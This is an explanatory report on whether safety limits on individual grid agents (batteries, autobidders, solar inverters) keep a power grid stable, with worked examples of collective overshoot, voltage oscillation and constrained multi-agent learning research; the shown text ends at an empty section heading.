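# Do safety limits on each agent keep a power grid safe? Evidence from learning bidders and controllers

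## How does a power grid stay in balance, and what limits do its agents obey?

A power grid is the network of lines and transformers that carries electricity from generators to consumers. A grid operator oversees the network, but the devices connected to it mostly belong to separate firms and households, and software runs more of them every year. Programs decide when a battery charges, what price a wind farm asks and how a solar installation responds when the voltage rises. Each of these agents works under per-agent constraints, which are limits an inspector could check by looking at that agent alone, such as a power rating, a cap on its bids or a budget for risk. System safety means that, across the whole grid, frequency, voltage, line flows and reserves all stay within their limits, at prices that no firm has distorted by holding back supply. Whether per-agent constraints are enough to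 secure system safety depends on how a grid works physically and how its participants earn their money.

### Frequency and voltage

The network itself stores almost no energy. Ahlqvist, Holmberg and Tangerås (2018) point out in *Centralization versus Decentralization in Electricity Markets* that the rotating mass of generators, motors and turbines is often the only slack. When people draw more power than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of that spinning mass, so the machines slow down; they speed up when the plants produce too much. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, tracks the machines' speed and so indicates the balance between supply and demand across the whole connected grid. The target is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in the United States.

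Large departures from the target can destroy electrical machines, so some disconnect automatically before that happens. This protects the owner's equipment, but when a generator disconnects because the frequency is low, the grid loses that generator's supply and the frequency falls further for everyone still connected. Enough disconnections bring the system down. After the 2011 blackout in the southwestern United States, operators needed about 12 hours to restore supply. Automatic disconnection is perhaps the plainest case of a per-agent constraint that can work against system safety, and it doesn't require software that learns.

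Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current, and unlike frequency it differs from street to street. It drops towards the end of a heavily loaded line and rises where rooftop panels feed in more power than the neighbourhood uses. Equipment tolerates a band around its rated voltage, and outside that band it may fail or switch off. The remedies are also largely local. *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set*, a guide by ISO New England, the grid operator for the northeastern corner of the United States, gives the example of a plant that is too expensive to be selected on price but runs anyway because one area of the network needs it to keep the voltage up.

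### Reserves

Even when traders match every sale to a purchase, the grid can fall out of balance, because a plant may fail or the wind may drop after trading stops. *Balancing services*, a guide by Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, therefore distinguishes commercial balance from physical balance. Operators cover the physical gap with reserves, which are generation, storage or flexible demand that they hold ready.

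In Europe, frequency containment reserve acts first, without any order from the operator. Each device measures the frequency and responds in proportion to the deviation. The Belgian operator's rules, summarised in Elia's *Activation for balancing*, require a reaction within 2 seconds and the full response within 30. A battery that has sold 10 megawatts (MW) of this reserve, all due at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, delivers 5 MW at 0.1 Hz. This stops the frequency from drifting further but cannot bring it back to 50 Hz, because the response shrinks as the deviation does.

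Automatic frequency restoration reserve does that job. Elia's computer sends each supplier a new output target every 4 seconds, and suppliers must be able to reach their full contribution within 5 minutes. If the gap is large or lasts, a person in the control room calls on manual restoration reserve, as *Balancing markets* by TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage grid operator, describes for the Netherlands. Elia allows 12.5 minutes for full delivery of the manual reserve. *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the same figure for the platform where its members exchange this reserve. The Bundesnetzagentur gives 15 minutes.

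Under the basic rule in ENTSO-E (2012), a grid needs enough containment reserve to withstand a reference incident, which is a specified sudden loss of generation, demand or a cable link, without the frequency passing its maximum permitted deviation. The reference incident is a large equipment failure, but thousands of small devices changing their output at the same moment could in principle cause a larger imbalance without any of them being faulty.

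### Auctions and prices

Most electricity is sold before anyone calls on a reserve. In a uniform-price auction, the operator ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, accepts them in that order until they cover demand, and pays every accepted seller the same price. The marginal plant, the one that would supply the next unit if demand rose, sets that price.

Suppose a grid has three plants of 100 MW each. A wind farm offers its power at €10 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a gas plant at €60 and an oil plant at €200, and each offer equals the plant's running cost. If demand is 180 MW, the wind farm runs at full output, the gas plant supplies the other 80 MW and the oil plant is idle. Both running plants receive €60 per MWh. In one hour the wind farm earns €5,000 more than its running cost, while the gas plant just covers its own.

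All competitive wholesale markets in the United States use this design, according to ISO New England, and the European Commission, quoted in Christie (2023), describes the EU's wholesale market in the same terms. The usual argument for the design is that it rewards honest offers. A plant that asks for more than its cost risks losing the sale, and it gains nothing by doing so when another plant's offer sets the price. This reasoning holds for a seller too small to move the price, but it is much weaker for a large seller, or for any seller in an hour when few rivals have spare capacity.

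One price for everyone works only while the lines can carry power to wherever people want it. Where lines fill up, many markets set a locational price at each point of the network. *Energy markets*, from the US federal energy regulator FERC, explains that in the markets FERC oversees, this price reflects the cost of the next unit of energy, the energy lost on the way and the congestion.

### Paying for deviations from schedule

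Auctions and private trades produce schedules, and actual output differs from them. In Europe every connection to the grid belongs to the portfolio of a balance responsible party (BRP), a market participant that pays or receives money for the difference between its schedule and what it delivered. TenneT's *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022) describes how the Netherlands prices these differences. If the grid operator has called only for extra supply during a 15-minute settlement period, the imbalance price normally equals the highest bid it activated.

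If that price is €200 per MWh, TenneT pays €400 to a BRP that delivered 2 MWh more than scheduled, because the extra energy helped close the gap. A BRP that delivered 2 MWh less than scheduled widened the gap, so it pays TenneT €400.

The helper in this example may have had no contract to provide reserves and may have discharged a battery in response to the published prices, a practice called passive balancing. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) reports that BRPs do this even in countries whose rules forbid it, because the imbalance price gives them an incentive to.

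The European default is a single price for both surpluses and shortages. The Netherlands, Spain and Portugal depart from it in periods when the operator has called for both more and less power, according to ENTSO-E's *TSOs’ Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology (ISHM)* (2026). In the Netherlands, a BRP with a shortage then generally pays the price of the upward bids, and a BRP with a surplus receives the usually lower price of the downward bids. A firm that deviated to help in the first five minutes can therefore get a poor price for the period as a whole.

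Settlement also counts only the total energy for the quarter-hour. Suppose a battery delivers 10 MW above its schedule for the first half of the period and 10 MW below it for the second half. Its imbalance is zero and the firm running it pays nothing, although the grid had to absorb a 20 MW swing in the middle, which can disturb the frequency. TenneT says that momentary deviations do not count as an immediate imbalance for the BRP, because its schedule is an amount of energy per 15 minutes.

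### Who decides what each plant produces

Under central dispatch, the grid operator decides what each plant produces, subject to the network's limits. In US markets, which work this way, producers submit their costs for starting up, idling and producing each extra unit, and the day before delivery the operator's software computes the cheapest plan that the network can carry. Most of Europe uses self-dispatch, though Italy dispatches centrally. Under self-dispatch, a producer sells a quantity of energy and chooses which of its plants will generate it.

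Centralised and decentralised systems differ most in the hours before delivery. Close to real time, as Ahlqvist and colleagues stress, every operator tells plants to raise or lower their output. Australia, the source of much of the public record on bidding software, has features of both systems. Ahlqvist and colleagues class it as decentralised because owners decide for themselves which plants to commit, but a central operator dispatches those plants every five minutes based on their offers.

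With perfect information, central dispatch would work better, because it takes the network into account from the start. European day-ahead trading often ignores congestion inside large price zones, and the operator has to correct the result afterwards. But real operators lack perfect information and depend on what producers tell them about their costs. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe several cases, including one in which a trading arm of JP Morgan paid $410 million in penalties after repeatedly exaggerating the idling costs it declared in California. They also find that US markets are slower to revise their plans when a wind forecast changes.

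### The agents, and how far they learn

Generators and batteries sell energy and reserves. Charging fleets, groups of electric cars whose charging one firm coordinates, move demand from one hour to another. Inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the alternating-current grid, adjust their output in response to the voltage or frequency they measure. Traders buy and sell on behalf of all of these, and New England's market also admits virtual traders, who own no equipment.

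A learning agent, in the strict sense, is software that changes its bids or control actions in response to the results of earlier ones. Few of the agents on today's grids clearly meet that definition. A battery that provides containment reserve follows a fixed rule that sets its power according to the frequency deviation. Other batteries run on optimisers, which compute the most profitable plan from current information and recompute it when the information changes. *Maximizing Battery Storage Profits via High-Frequency Intraday Trading* (Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimiser for European-style continuous trading that revises the battery's position as new orders arrive, within market rules and the battery's technical limits. A pure optimiser can react within moments, but it does not change its method in response to past profits.

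Many battery owners buy or build an autobidder, software that computes and submits a battery's market bids. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as using an algorithm with pre-defined instructions to settle at least one element of a bid with little or no human intervention. According to the bulletin, auto-bidding accounts for the vast majority of rebids (changes to bids already submitted) by batteries and renewable plants. The data firm Modo Energy (2025) counted about 30,000 energy bids a day in Australia's main market in 2025, up from 5,000 in 2021, and attributes much of the increase to batteries.

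How autobidders work is mostly a trade secret, but Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes one of the most widely used systems in Australia. Fluence told the regulator that its product uses machine learning to forecast prices, then optimises bids within the owner's instructions, the market rules and the battery's physical limits. Human traders can override the result. Fluence has an interest in making its product seem well controlled, but its account is specific and fits the regulator's own definition.

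Even so, a learned forecast differs from a fixed rule. If a supplier retrains its forecaster on recent prices, and its customers' bids helped set those prices, then the results of earlier bids indirectly affect later ones.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it can find strategies that its designers never considered.

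Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to many grid problems, but putting it into operation has been hard. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) attributes this to safety constraints, the amount of experience training requires, and the need to perform well in rare emergencies. Fluence calls the method impractical for battery bidding because it cannot reliably enforce limits such as the terms of a battery's warranty.

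A learned controller for an industrial energy plant outperformed a rule-based one in simulation but not on the real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that over 90 simulated days, the learned controller ran the plant for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the rule-based one. Over three days on the real plant, the learned controller cost 8.6 cents and the rule-based one 8.3. The learned controller also did slightly better in simulation on security of supply, which is measured in kelvin (lower is better), but on the real plant it scored 3.5 and the rule-based one 1.1. The real test was short and covered one plant rather than a grid, but the learned controller lost its advantage even though the simulator had been calibrated to that plant.

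### Limits on a single agent

Per-agent constraints are physical, financial or legal. Physical constraints describe what the equipment can do or withstand. A 50 MW battery cannot deliver 60 MW, or any power at all once it is empty, and a steam plant can raise its output only so fast. Financial constraints protect the owner's money. For example, a trading firm might forbid its software from taking any position that could lose more than €50,000 in a day. Fluence describes customers who include their risk tolerance in the optimisation in this way, alongside the plant's limits.

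Legal constraints, such as bid caps, come from statute, market rules and contracts. Australia's rules also prohibit false or misleading bids and require that a plant be able to carry out its bid. The Australian Energy Regulator holds the market participant responsible for following these rules even when an outside supplier's software wrote the bid, and warns that the supplier may also be liable.

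An inspector with access to one battery, its records and its bids could check every one of these limits. The ban on cartels in the same bulletin prohibits competitors from rigging bids or coordinating their conduct, and the regulator expects a software supplier to form each customer's bids independently. This ban binds each firm, but it is not a per-agent constraint, because checking compliance requires comparing several agents.

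### Three collective failures

Instability is a disturbance that grows, or keeps swinging, because agents respond to the effects of one another's responses. Overshoot can cause it. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and 50 batteries respond to the same price by adding 5 MW each. Every battery has stayed within its rating and helped to fill the shortage, but together they have created a surplus of 150 MW.

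A reserve shortfall means the operator has less reserve than it needs to withstand the next incident. Batteries could cause one, even if each stayed within its limits, if they all sold their energy during the same evening peak and were empty when a power plant failed an hour later.

Price spikes need more careful interpretation, because a high price often means the market is working as intended. The three plants from the earlier auction can produce the same spike in two ways.

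| Situation | Demand | Gas plant's offer | Price per MWh | Gas plant's hourly margin over running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 180 MW | 100 MW at €60 | €60 | €0 |
| Scarcity | 210 MW | 100 MW at €60 | €200 | €14,000 |
| Withholding | 180 MW | 70 MW at €60, 30 MW at €250 | €200 | €9,800 |

In the scarcity case, demand has outgrown the cheap plants and the grid needs the oil plant. The price of €200 reflects a real cost, and it gives consumers a reason to use less power and investors a reason to build more capacity. In the withholding case, the cheap capacity exists, but the gas plant's owner has offered 30 MW of it at too high a price to sell, so the oil plant must supply the last 10 MW. The owner sells less but earns far more, and buyers pay €36,000 for an hour that would have cost them €10,800. The ability to do this profitably is called market power. A bid cap of €1,000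 would not prevent it here, because both of the owner's offers are well below that level.

Outsiders can see the price and the offers but not the reasons behind them. Australian rules require the regulator to report on extreme prices. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity prices above $5,000/MWh* (2025) lists the significant rebids for several days in South Australia in July and August 2025. An opinion article on the news site RenewEconomy argues that such prices are a good sign of market power because they are well above every generator's short-run cost.

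When supply is nearly exhausted, even a competitive price can rise above every plant's running cost until some buyers drop out. Battery owners also have to consider that energy sold now can't be sold later. An owner who charged a battery at €20 and expects to sell at €500 in an hour has good reason to refuse €400 now, even if the owner has no market power. To tell whether such an offer is withholding, an investigator has to work out what the owner would have asked if the offer could not move the price, and that depends on the owner's forecast at the time.

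## When do limits on each agent make the whole system safe?

At a given moment, each agent i takes an action aᵢ, such as setting its battery's power output. A per-agent constraint keeps aᵢ inside a set Sᵢ, for example all outputs from 0 to 5 MW. The system is safe only if the full list of actions (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) lies in a set S. The individual limits therefore guarantee safety only if every combination of allowed actions, however unlikely, lies in S, or in symbols S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ ⊆ S.

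*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of why it is hard to make a whole system safe by limiting each agent. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. No pair of individual limits allows exactly the other three combinations. If both agents may choose 1, the unsafe combination is possible. If each agent may choose only what is safe regardless of the other's choice, both must always choose 0, which rules out two safe combinations, one of which may have been the most useful.

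### A shared line

Suppose ten batteries, each capped at 5 MW, share a line that can carry 40 MW. If all ten discharge at their caps, they send 50 MW and overload the line, even though each battery complies with its limit. Lowering the caps to 4 MW prevents this, because the total can't exceed 40 MW. But when only three batteries are active, the lower caps hold them to 12 MW, even though they could deliver 15 MW and the line could carry it.

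The lower caps rule out many safe combinations if the dangerous ones are rare. Suppose each battery's output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5 MW, independently of the others. The total then exceeds 40 MW about once in 3,600 draws. To prevent this, the 4 MW caps rule out about 89% of all possible combinations, nearly all of them harmless. An operator might reasonably prefer to leave the caps at 5 MW and accept the risk.

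But that risk is small only because the batteries act independently. If all ten discharge at full power whenever the price passes €300, they overload the line each time, even though their caps have not changed.

The operator could also give the batteries unequal shares that add up to 40 MW and revise them every hour. This recovers much of the wasted capacity, but somebody must know which batteries are active and tell the others. Inspecting one battery could still show whether it respected its share, but not whether all the shares added up to 40 MW.

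### Agents that respond to one another

On the shared line, the agents' actions simply add up. Instability, by contrast, develops over time.

Suppose the grid starts 100 MW short, which gives an underlying imbalance D of −100 MW. Each agent measures the imbalance that remains and, one step later, supplies 0.1 MW for every megawatt of shortage or absorbs 0.1 MW for every megawatt of surplus. If x(t) is the remaining imbalance at step t, then

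x(t+1) = D − K x(t),

where K is the number of agents multiplied by each one's response. K is the loop gain: how strongly all the agents together respond to a deviation, relative to its size. Five agents give a K of 0.5 and twelve give 1.2. The table shows the remaining imbalance in megawatts, with one extra column for twelve batteries that can each deliver or absorb at most 10 MW.

| Step | 5 agents | 12 agents | 12 agents rated at 10 MW |
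|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | −50 | +20 | +20 |
| 2 | −75 | −124 | −124 |
| 3 | −62.5 | +48.8 | +20 |
| 4 | −68.8 | −158.6 | −124 |

With five agents, the imbalance settles at D / (1 + K), or about −67 MW, and slower reserves would have to close the rest. Each step multiplies the distance from this resting point by −K, so the distance shrinks when K is below 1 and grows when K is above 1. With twelve agents, the resting point is closer to zero, at about −45 MW, but the system never reaches it. The agents first respond with 120 MW to a gap of 100 MW, and each overshoot leads to a larger one in the other direction.

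Real batteries can't deliver ever more power, so the growth has to stop. When the shortage reaches 124 MW, each battery should deliver 12.4 MW under the rule, but it delivers only its rated 10 MW. Together the batteries supply 120 MW, which leaves a surplus of 20 MW. Each then absorbs 2 MW, the shortage returns to 124 MW, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The ratings limit the size of the swing but do not end it, because they take effect only far from the resting point and the agents still respond as strongly as before when close to it.

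No agent breaks a limit during this swing, and each of the twelve batteries has the same setting as each of the five.

A much lower rating would stop the swing. At 4 MW each, the twelve batteries would run at full power and leave a steady shortage of 52 MW, so stability again requires leaving capacity unused. Slower reactions also help. If each battery moves only halfway to its new target at every step, the system settles as long as K is below 3 instead of 1, so it is stable with twelve batteries but not with thirty.

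The model is deliberately simple. It uses a single number K, but inverters along a street affect one another's voltage by different amounts, so for them a condition on a matrix replaces K. The model also assumes that agents follow a fixed rule, whereas balancing parties that anticipate each other's moves are playing a game.

### Conditions that are sufficient

Limits on each agent are enough when every safety requirement depends on only one agent. If the only danger is that a battery overheats, and no battery warms another, a temperature limit on each battery protects them all. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that many safety requirements cannot be split into separate requirements for each agent. For instance, whether two vehicles collide depends on both their positions.

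When the system limit applies to a sum, the operator can divide the total among the agents in advance. The 4 MW caps do this for the line, and the same method works for loop gain. An operator who expects at most 50 agents and wants K to stay at or below 0.8 can limit each agent's response to 0.016. This guarantees the target only for up to 50 agents. When the 63rd agent connects, K passes 1, even if every agent is within its limit. With only five agents connected, K is 0.08, and they reduce a 100 MW shortage only to 93 MW.

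An assume-guarantee contract is more flexible. Each agent guarantees that its behaviour will stay within certain bounds if its neighbours stay within theirs. Whatever an agent assumes about its neighbours must be covered by their guarantees.

If two controllers each face an outside disturbance of up to 1 unit and also pick up half of the other's deviation (a gain of 0.5), both can stay within a limit of 2 units. Each then faces at most 1 unit from outside and 1 unit from the other. If each instead picks up 1.2 times the other's deviation, a limit of b units would require 1 + 1.2b to be no larger than b, which is impossible for any positive b. A pair of limits that each controller can keep as long as the other does is called a contract. Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018) prove in *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that two such systems have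 a valid contract exactly when the product of their gains is below 1. A bound on this product, the loop gain, is therefore a special case of a contract.

For some systems, checking each agent separately gives the same answer as checking the whole system. Cherkaoui Dekkaki, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Invariance is Compositional for Continuous-time Systems* for systems in which each agent has its own safe range. Under mild technical conditions, the whole system stays within those ranges if and only if each agent stays within its own range whatever its neighbours do within theirs.

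One example is a simulated direct-current microgrid with 100 generating units, each of which must keep its voltage between 47.2 and 48.6 volts. The units follow a fixed rule and do not learn. At 47.2 volts, the rule makes a unit inject 13 amperes. Its local load takes at most 12 and its neighbours, which are at 47.2 volts or above, take nothing, so the voltage must rise. At 48.6 volts, the rule makes the unit draw 1 ampere, so the voltage must fall. Two such checks per unit, 200 in all, show that the microgrid is safe, and each new unit needs only two more.

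This is the best case for per-agent constraints because each unit has its own safe range and reacts without delay. By contrast, the limit on the 40 MW line applies to a total, and the twelve batteries overshoot because each acts on a measurement that is one step old.

The bounds in a contract usually have to come from someone who can see the whole network. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated network with nine connection points, using a central optimisation to find a compatible set of bounds. Each location then received a supervisor, a program that overrides the local controller only when the location is about to leave its agreed range. These local limits kept frequency within its bound throughout the simulation because the central calculation had already taken each location's neighbours into account.

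A contract also makes every agent depend on the others' compliance. *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023), which applies contracts to a standard model of a regional grid, notes that a false assumption removes every guarantee that relied on it. If a software failure takes one battery outside its agreed range, its neighbours may no longer be able to meet their own guarantees.

Contracts can recover some of the capacity that fixed caps waste. If a contract keeps two of the ten batteries on the shared line off for the next hour, the other eight can safely run at 5 MW. Adalat and colleagues automate such contracts for learning agents. Before training, their program searches for sets of commitments, checks each complete set against a model of the environment and turns it into a list of permitted actions for each agent. In one of their test environments, two agents stand on plates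 that hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner could never safely enter without a commitment that the others will stay on the plates.

They prove that any combination of permitted actions is safe at every step, both during and after training. In three of their six environments, no workable set of purely independent limits met the safety requirement they chose, so the promises were essential. The proof assumes that the model of the environment is finite and accurate, that agents can work out their permitted actions from what they observe, and that contracts change only between episodes. A real grid does not meet these conditions well, because devices connect at any hour and no operator has a complete model of household equipment.

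### What constrained learning methods prove

Most research on safe learning with several agents uses a weaker kind of limit. In a Markov game, all agents choose actions at each step, and their actions together determine the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. A constrained Markov game adds costs, such as 1 for every step in which a line is overloaded. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agents look for policies that earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. This limit may apply to each agent's own cost or to a cost they share.

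A limit on each agent's average behavior does little to prevent rare events that agents cause together. Suppose each of the ten batteries may average at most 0.25 MW over the year, and each discharges at 5 MW in 5% of hours, exactly meeting the limit. The line overloads only when nine or more discharge at once. This happens about twice in 100 billion hours if the batteries choose their hours independently, but in one hour out of twenty if they all follow the same price and so discharge in the same hours.

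Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter kinds of constraint, including limits at every step, on the probability of failure, and on the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. These help when an agent's average is acceptable but its worst moments are not. They do not help here if they apply to each battery separately, because in both cases each battery outputs 5 MW for 5% of hours and nothing for the rest. Only a constraint on the batteries together can distinguish the two cases.

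A shared penalty supplies such a constraint, but it makes learning harder. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation and divides the penalty in proportion. In simulated transport tasks, its agents finished safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as agents trained with other constrained methods. The method needs a model detailed enough for this calculation. It limits the expected size of the worst violation in an episode, so individual violations can still occur.

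Kushwaha and colleagues describe MACPO, a method with stronger proofs. Its agents update their policies one after another, each by a limited amount. If they start from policies that meet the constraints, the team's expected reward never falls and every agent's expected costs stay within their thresholds after each round. The guarantee therefore holds during training, when many methods allow violations. But it covers only expected costs, and training needs a central program with access to all the agents. A related method, Scal-MAPPO-L, instead uses information from agents within a few links of each other.

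Neither method has been tested with nearly as many agents as a grid has. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) reports that experiments with MACPO reached 8 agents and those with Scal-MAPPO-L reached 12. The paper's own method runs with up to 1,000. The paper also tests it on a grid problem in which simulated buildings with solar panels and batteries share a limit on the power they draw.

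In this method, each building keeps its own number, which works like a price on grid power. The number rises when the building draws more than an equal share of the limit and falls when it draws less. Neighbouring buildings repeatedly average their numbers, so they all end up with nearly the same price. A building with high demand can then use more than an equal share while others use less.

In the main experiment, seven buildings had to keep their average draw from the grid below 27% of peak demand. With the averaging switched on, they met the limit and served their demand at a cost within 0.1% of what a central coordinator achieved. With it switched off, the same trained policies also met the limit, but only by postponing some demand indefinitely, which a check of the limit alone would not have detected. The two buildings with the highest demand needed more than an equal share of the power,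 but their policies had no information that neighbouring buildings had power to spare.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove a bound on how far the buildings can exceed the shared limit, and the bound shrinks as the communication network becomes better connected. But the limit is a long-run average, and they explicitly accept temporary violations, so a line that overheats within minutes needs a stricter limit. The proof does not cover the separate requirement that each building's demand is eventually met, although the experiments satisfied it.

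The proof's main assumption is separable dynamics, meaning that no agent's action changes another agent's state. This is reasonable for batteries in different buildings, since charging one does not empty another. It fails for voltage and frequency, where each agent's action changes what the others measure next. The theorem that scales to 1,000 agents therefore does not cover the feedback that made twelve batteries swing. For agents that affect one another, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues cite a result that constrained cooperative learning is computationally intractable in general.

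*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) cites proofs that when agents have identical goals, learning converges to a Nash equilibrium, even with constraints. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The paper also notes that existing decentralised methods let every agent observe the state of the entire system, which no battery owner can do. Competing firms do not have identical goals, so the proofs do not cover them, and Kushwaha and colleagues list safe learning among competitors as an open problem.

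### What changes when agents learn

If every combination of permitted actions is safe, agents can change their behaviour as they learn without making the system unsafe. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues and the 4 MW caps both rely on this condition.

The difficulty arises when an operator has accepted looser limits because the agents have behaved harmlessly within them. The 5 MW caps looked acceptable as long as the batteries acted independently, but nothing enforced that independence. Batteries that learn from the same price history may start discharging in the same hours, especially if they run the same software, even though each stays within its fixed set Sᵢ.

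Learning can also raise the loop gain. Suppose the five agents that settled smoothly each learn that a stronger response earns more, as it might where they are paid the imbalance price for every megawatt-hour that helps reduce the imbalance. If each raises its response from 0.1 to 0.25, K rises from 0.5 to 1.25 and the system stops settling, even though no new agent has connected and no power rating has changed.

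Fixed rules can also produce both problems, as the twelve batteries did. But an operator who knows the rules and the number of devices can calculate K in advance, and the result holds until someone changes a setting. With learning agents, K can change even if nobody changes a setting. Each agent also adapts to the others while they adapt to it, which Kushwaha and colleagues list as an unsolved problem in the field. If five learning controllers passed a test in the spring, their responses may have changed since, so the operator would have to measure them again to know whether K is still below 1.

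## Can voltage controllers that are each stable become unstable together?

Voltage control has no single loop gain like the K of the twelve batteries, because an inverter changes the voltage at its own connection point more than at its neighbours'. But just two inverters can produce the same kind of swing.

### How an inverter corrects its voltage

In an alternating-current network, voltage and current both reverse direction many times a second. When the two fall out of step, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between a device and the grid without delivering any energy overall. A solar inverter can raise the local voltage by injecting reactive power and lower it by absorbing some, while its owner still sells nearly the same amount of energy. The inverter's rating limits how much reactive power it can inject or absorb. An inverter rated at 5 kilovolt-amperes that is delivering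 4 kilowatts (kW) of solar power can inject or absorb up to 3 kilovars, because the squares of the two outputs can add up to at most the square of the rating.

Under the most common rule, droop control, the inverter measures the voltage at its own terminals and sets its reactive power in proportion to the deviation from a target. The slope is the amount of reactive power per volt of deviation. Many versions add a deadband, a range around the target in which the inverter does nothing. The rule needs no communication, which suits local networks, where operators monitor only a small portion of the connection points (Li, Qu and Dahleh, 2014, *Real-time decentralized voltage control in distribution networks*). The technical standard IEEE 1547 includes droop control, but badly chosen slopes can make droop control unstable, according to *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized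 Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

To see why, write the voltages at all the inverters as a list v and their reactive power as a list q. At each step t,

v(t) = v₀ + X q(t)

q(t+1) = −K (v(t) − v_ref).

Here v₀ is the voltages without any reactive power from the inverters, and it depends on sunshine and demand. K contains the inverters' slopes, and v_ref contains their target voltages. Each entry of the matrix X gives the effect of one inverter's reactive power on the voltage at another. In the usual approximation, this effect is larger when the two inverters share more of the path to the substation, so neighbours at the far end of a long line affect each other strongly.

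Each step multiplies the deviation from the resting point by −KX. The deviation shrinks toward zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of KX, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches one particular pattern of voltages.

### Two inverters on one line

Suppose two identical inverters sit near the end of the same line. In suitable units, one unit of reactive power from either inverter changes its own voltage by 1 volt and the other's by 0.8 volts, so X = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Both inverters have a slope of 0.7, and sunshine has pushed both voltages 10 volts above target. The table shows how far the voltage is from its target, in volts.

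| Step | One inverter active | Both active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 1 | +3.0 | −2.6 |
| 2 | +7.9 | +13.3 |
| 3 | +4.5 | −6.7 |
| 4 | +6.9 | +18.5 |

With one inverter acting alone, the gain is 0.7 and the voltage settles at 5.9 volts above target. When both act, each still absorbs 7 units at the first step. Its own 7 units would have left its voltage 3 volts too high, but the neighbour's 7 units lower it by another 5.6 volts, to 2.6 volts below target. Each voltage now changes by 1.8 volts for every unit that both inverters absorb, so the gain is 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The inverters' ratings would eventually limit the size of the swings but not stop them, as happened with the batteries.

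The other eigenvalue of KX applies when one voltage is too high and the other too low by the same amount. It is only 0.14 because the two corrections then largely cancel. The dangerous disturbances push both voltages the same way, as happens on a sunny afternoon.

Each inverter is stable when tested alone, but the pair settles only if their common slope is below 0.56. Adding a third inverter with the same coupling lowers that limit to 0.38, and adding a fourth lowers it to 0.29.

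### From the theorem to a simulated feeder

Farivar, Chen and Low presented an analysis of this kind at a control conference in Florence in 2013. Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018), in *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, extended it to rules with curved responses, deadbands and limited reactive power. They prove that the voltages settle if the largest singular value of KX is below 1, where K now holds each inverter's steepest slope. This value equals the spectral radius when all the slopes are equal but can exceed it when they differ, which makes the test more cautious. A quicker sufficient check is whether the steepest slope of any inverter times the largest row total in X is below 1.

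The same paper simulates five solar plants on a feeder (the local network fed by one substation) run by the utility Southern California Edison. The plants all follow the same fixed droop rule, and the simulation uses the full equations for alternating-current power rather than the linear model above. Voltages settle for slopes up to 26 (0.26 megavars for each 1% of voltage) and keep swinging for steeper ones.

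The paper's line data can be used to calculate how much interaction lowers this limit. By the linear condition, any one of the five plants would be stable alone up to a slope of at least 106. The five together should become unstable at about 27, close to what the simulation found. At slopes between about 27 and 106, the group would be unstable even though each plant would pass a stability test on its own.

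Higher demand can also make local control unstable. In *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks* (2013), a related local rule on a 34-point test network stopped settling when demand rose to three times its original level, and produced large swings at 3.5 times. X does not depend on demand in the linear model, so a check based on X alone would miss this effect. Both papers rely on simulation, and an oscillation measured on a working feeder would be stronger evidence.

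Lower slopes restore stability but correct less of the voltage deviation. With slopes of 0.5, the voltages at the two inverters in the example settle 5.3 volts above target. With slopes of 0.7, the resting point is only 4.4 volts above target, but the voltages never reach it. Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off on the Edison feeder, where steeper slopes brought the resting voltage closer to its nominal value until the voltages no longer settled.

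Their preferred remedy, which also steadied the batteries, is for each inverter to move only part of the way to its new setting. If both inverters in the example move halfway, the multiplier on the swing changes from −1.26 to −0.13, so the swing dies out almost at once. The resting point stays the same. However, the largest safe fraction is 2/(1 + λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of KX. This limit is about 0.88 here and falls as inverters join, so the choice of fraction also depends on the network. *Signal-Anticipation in Local Voltage Control in Distribution Systems* (2018) finds that inverters settle under a looser condition when they allow for the effect of their own reactive power on the voltage they measure.

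### Learned controllers with a guaranteed shape

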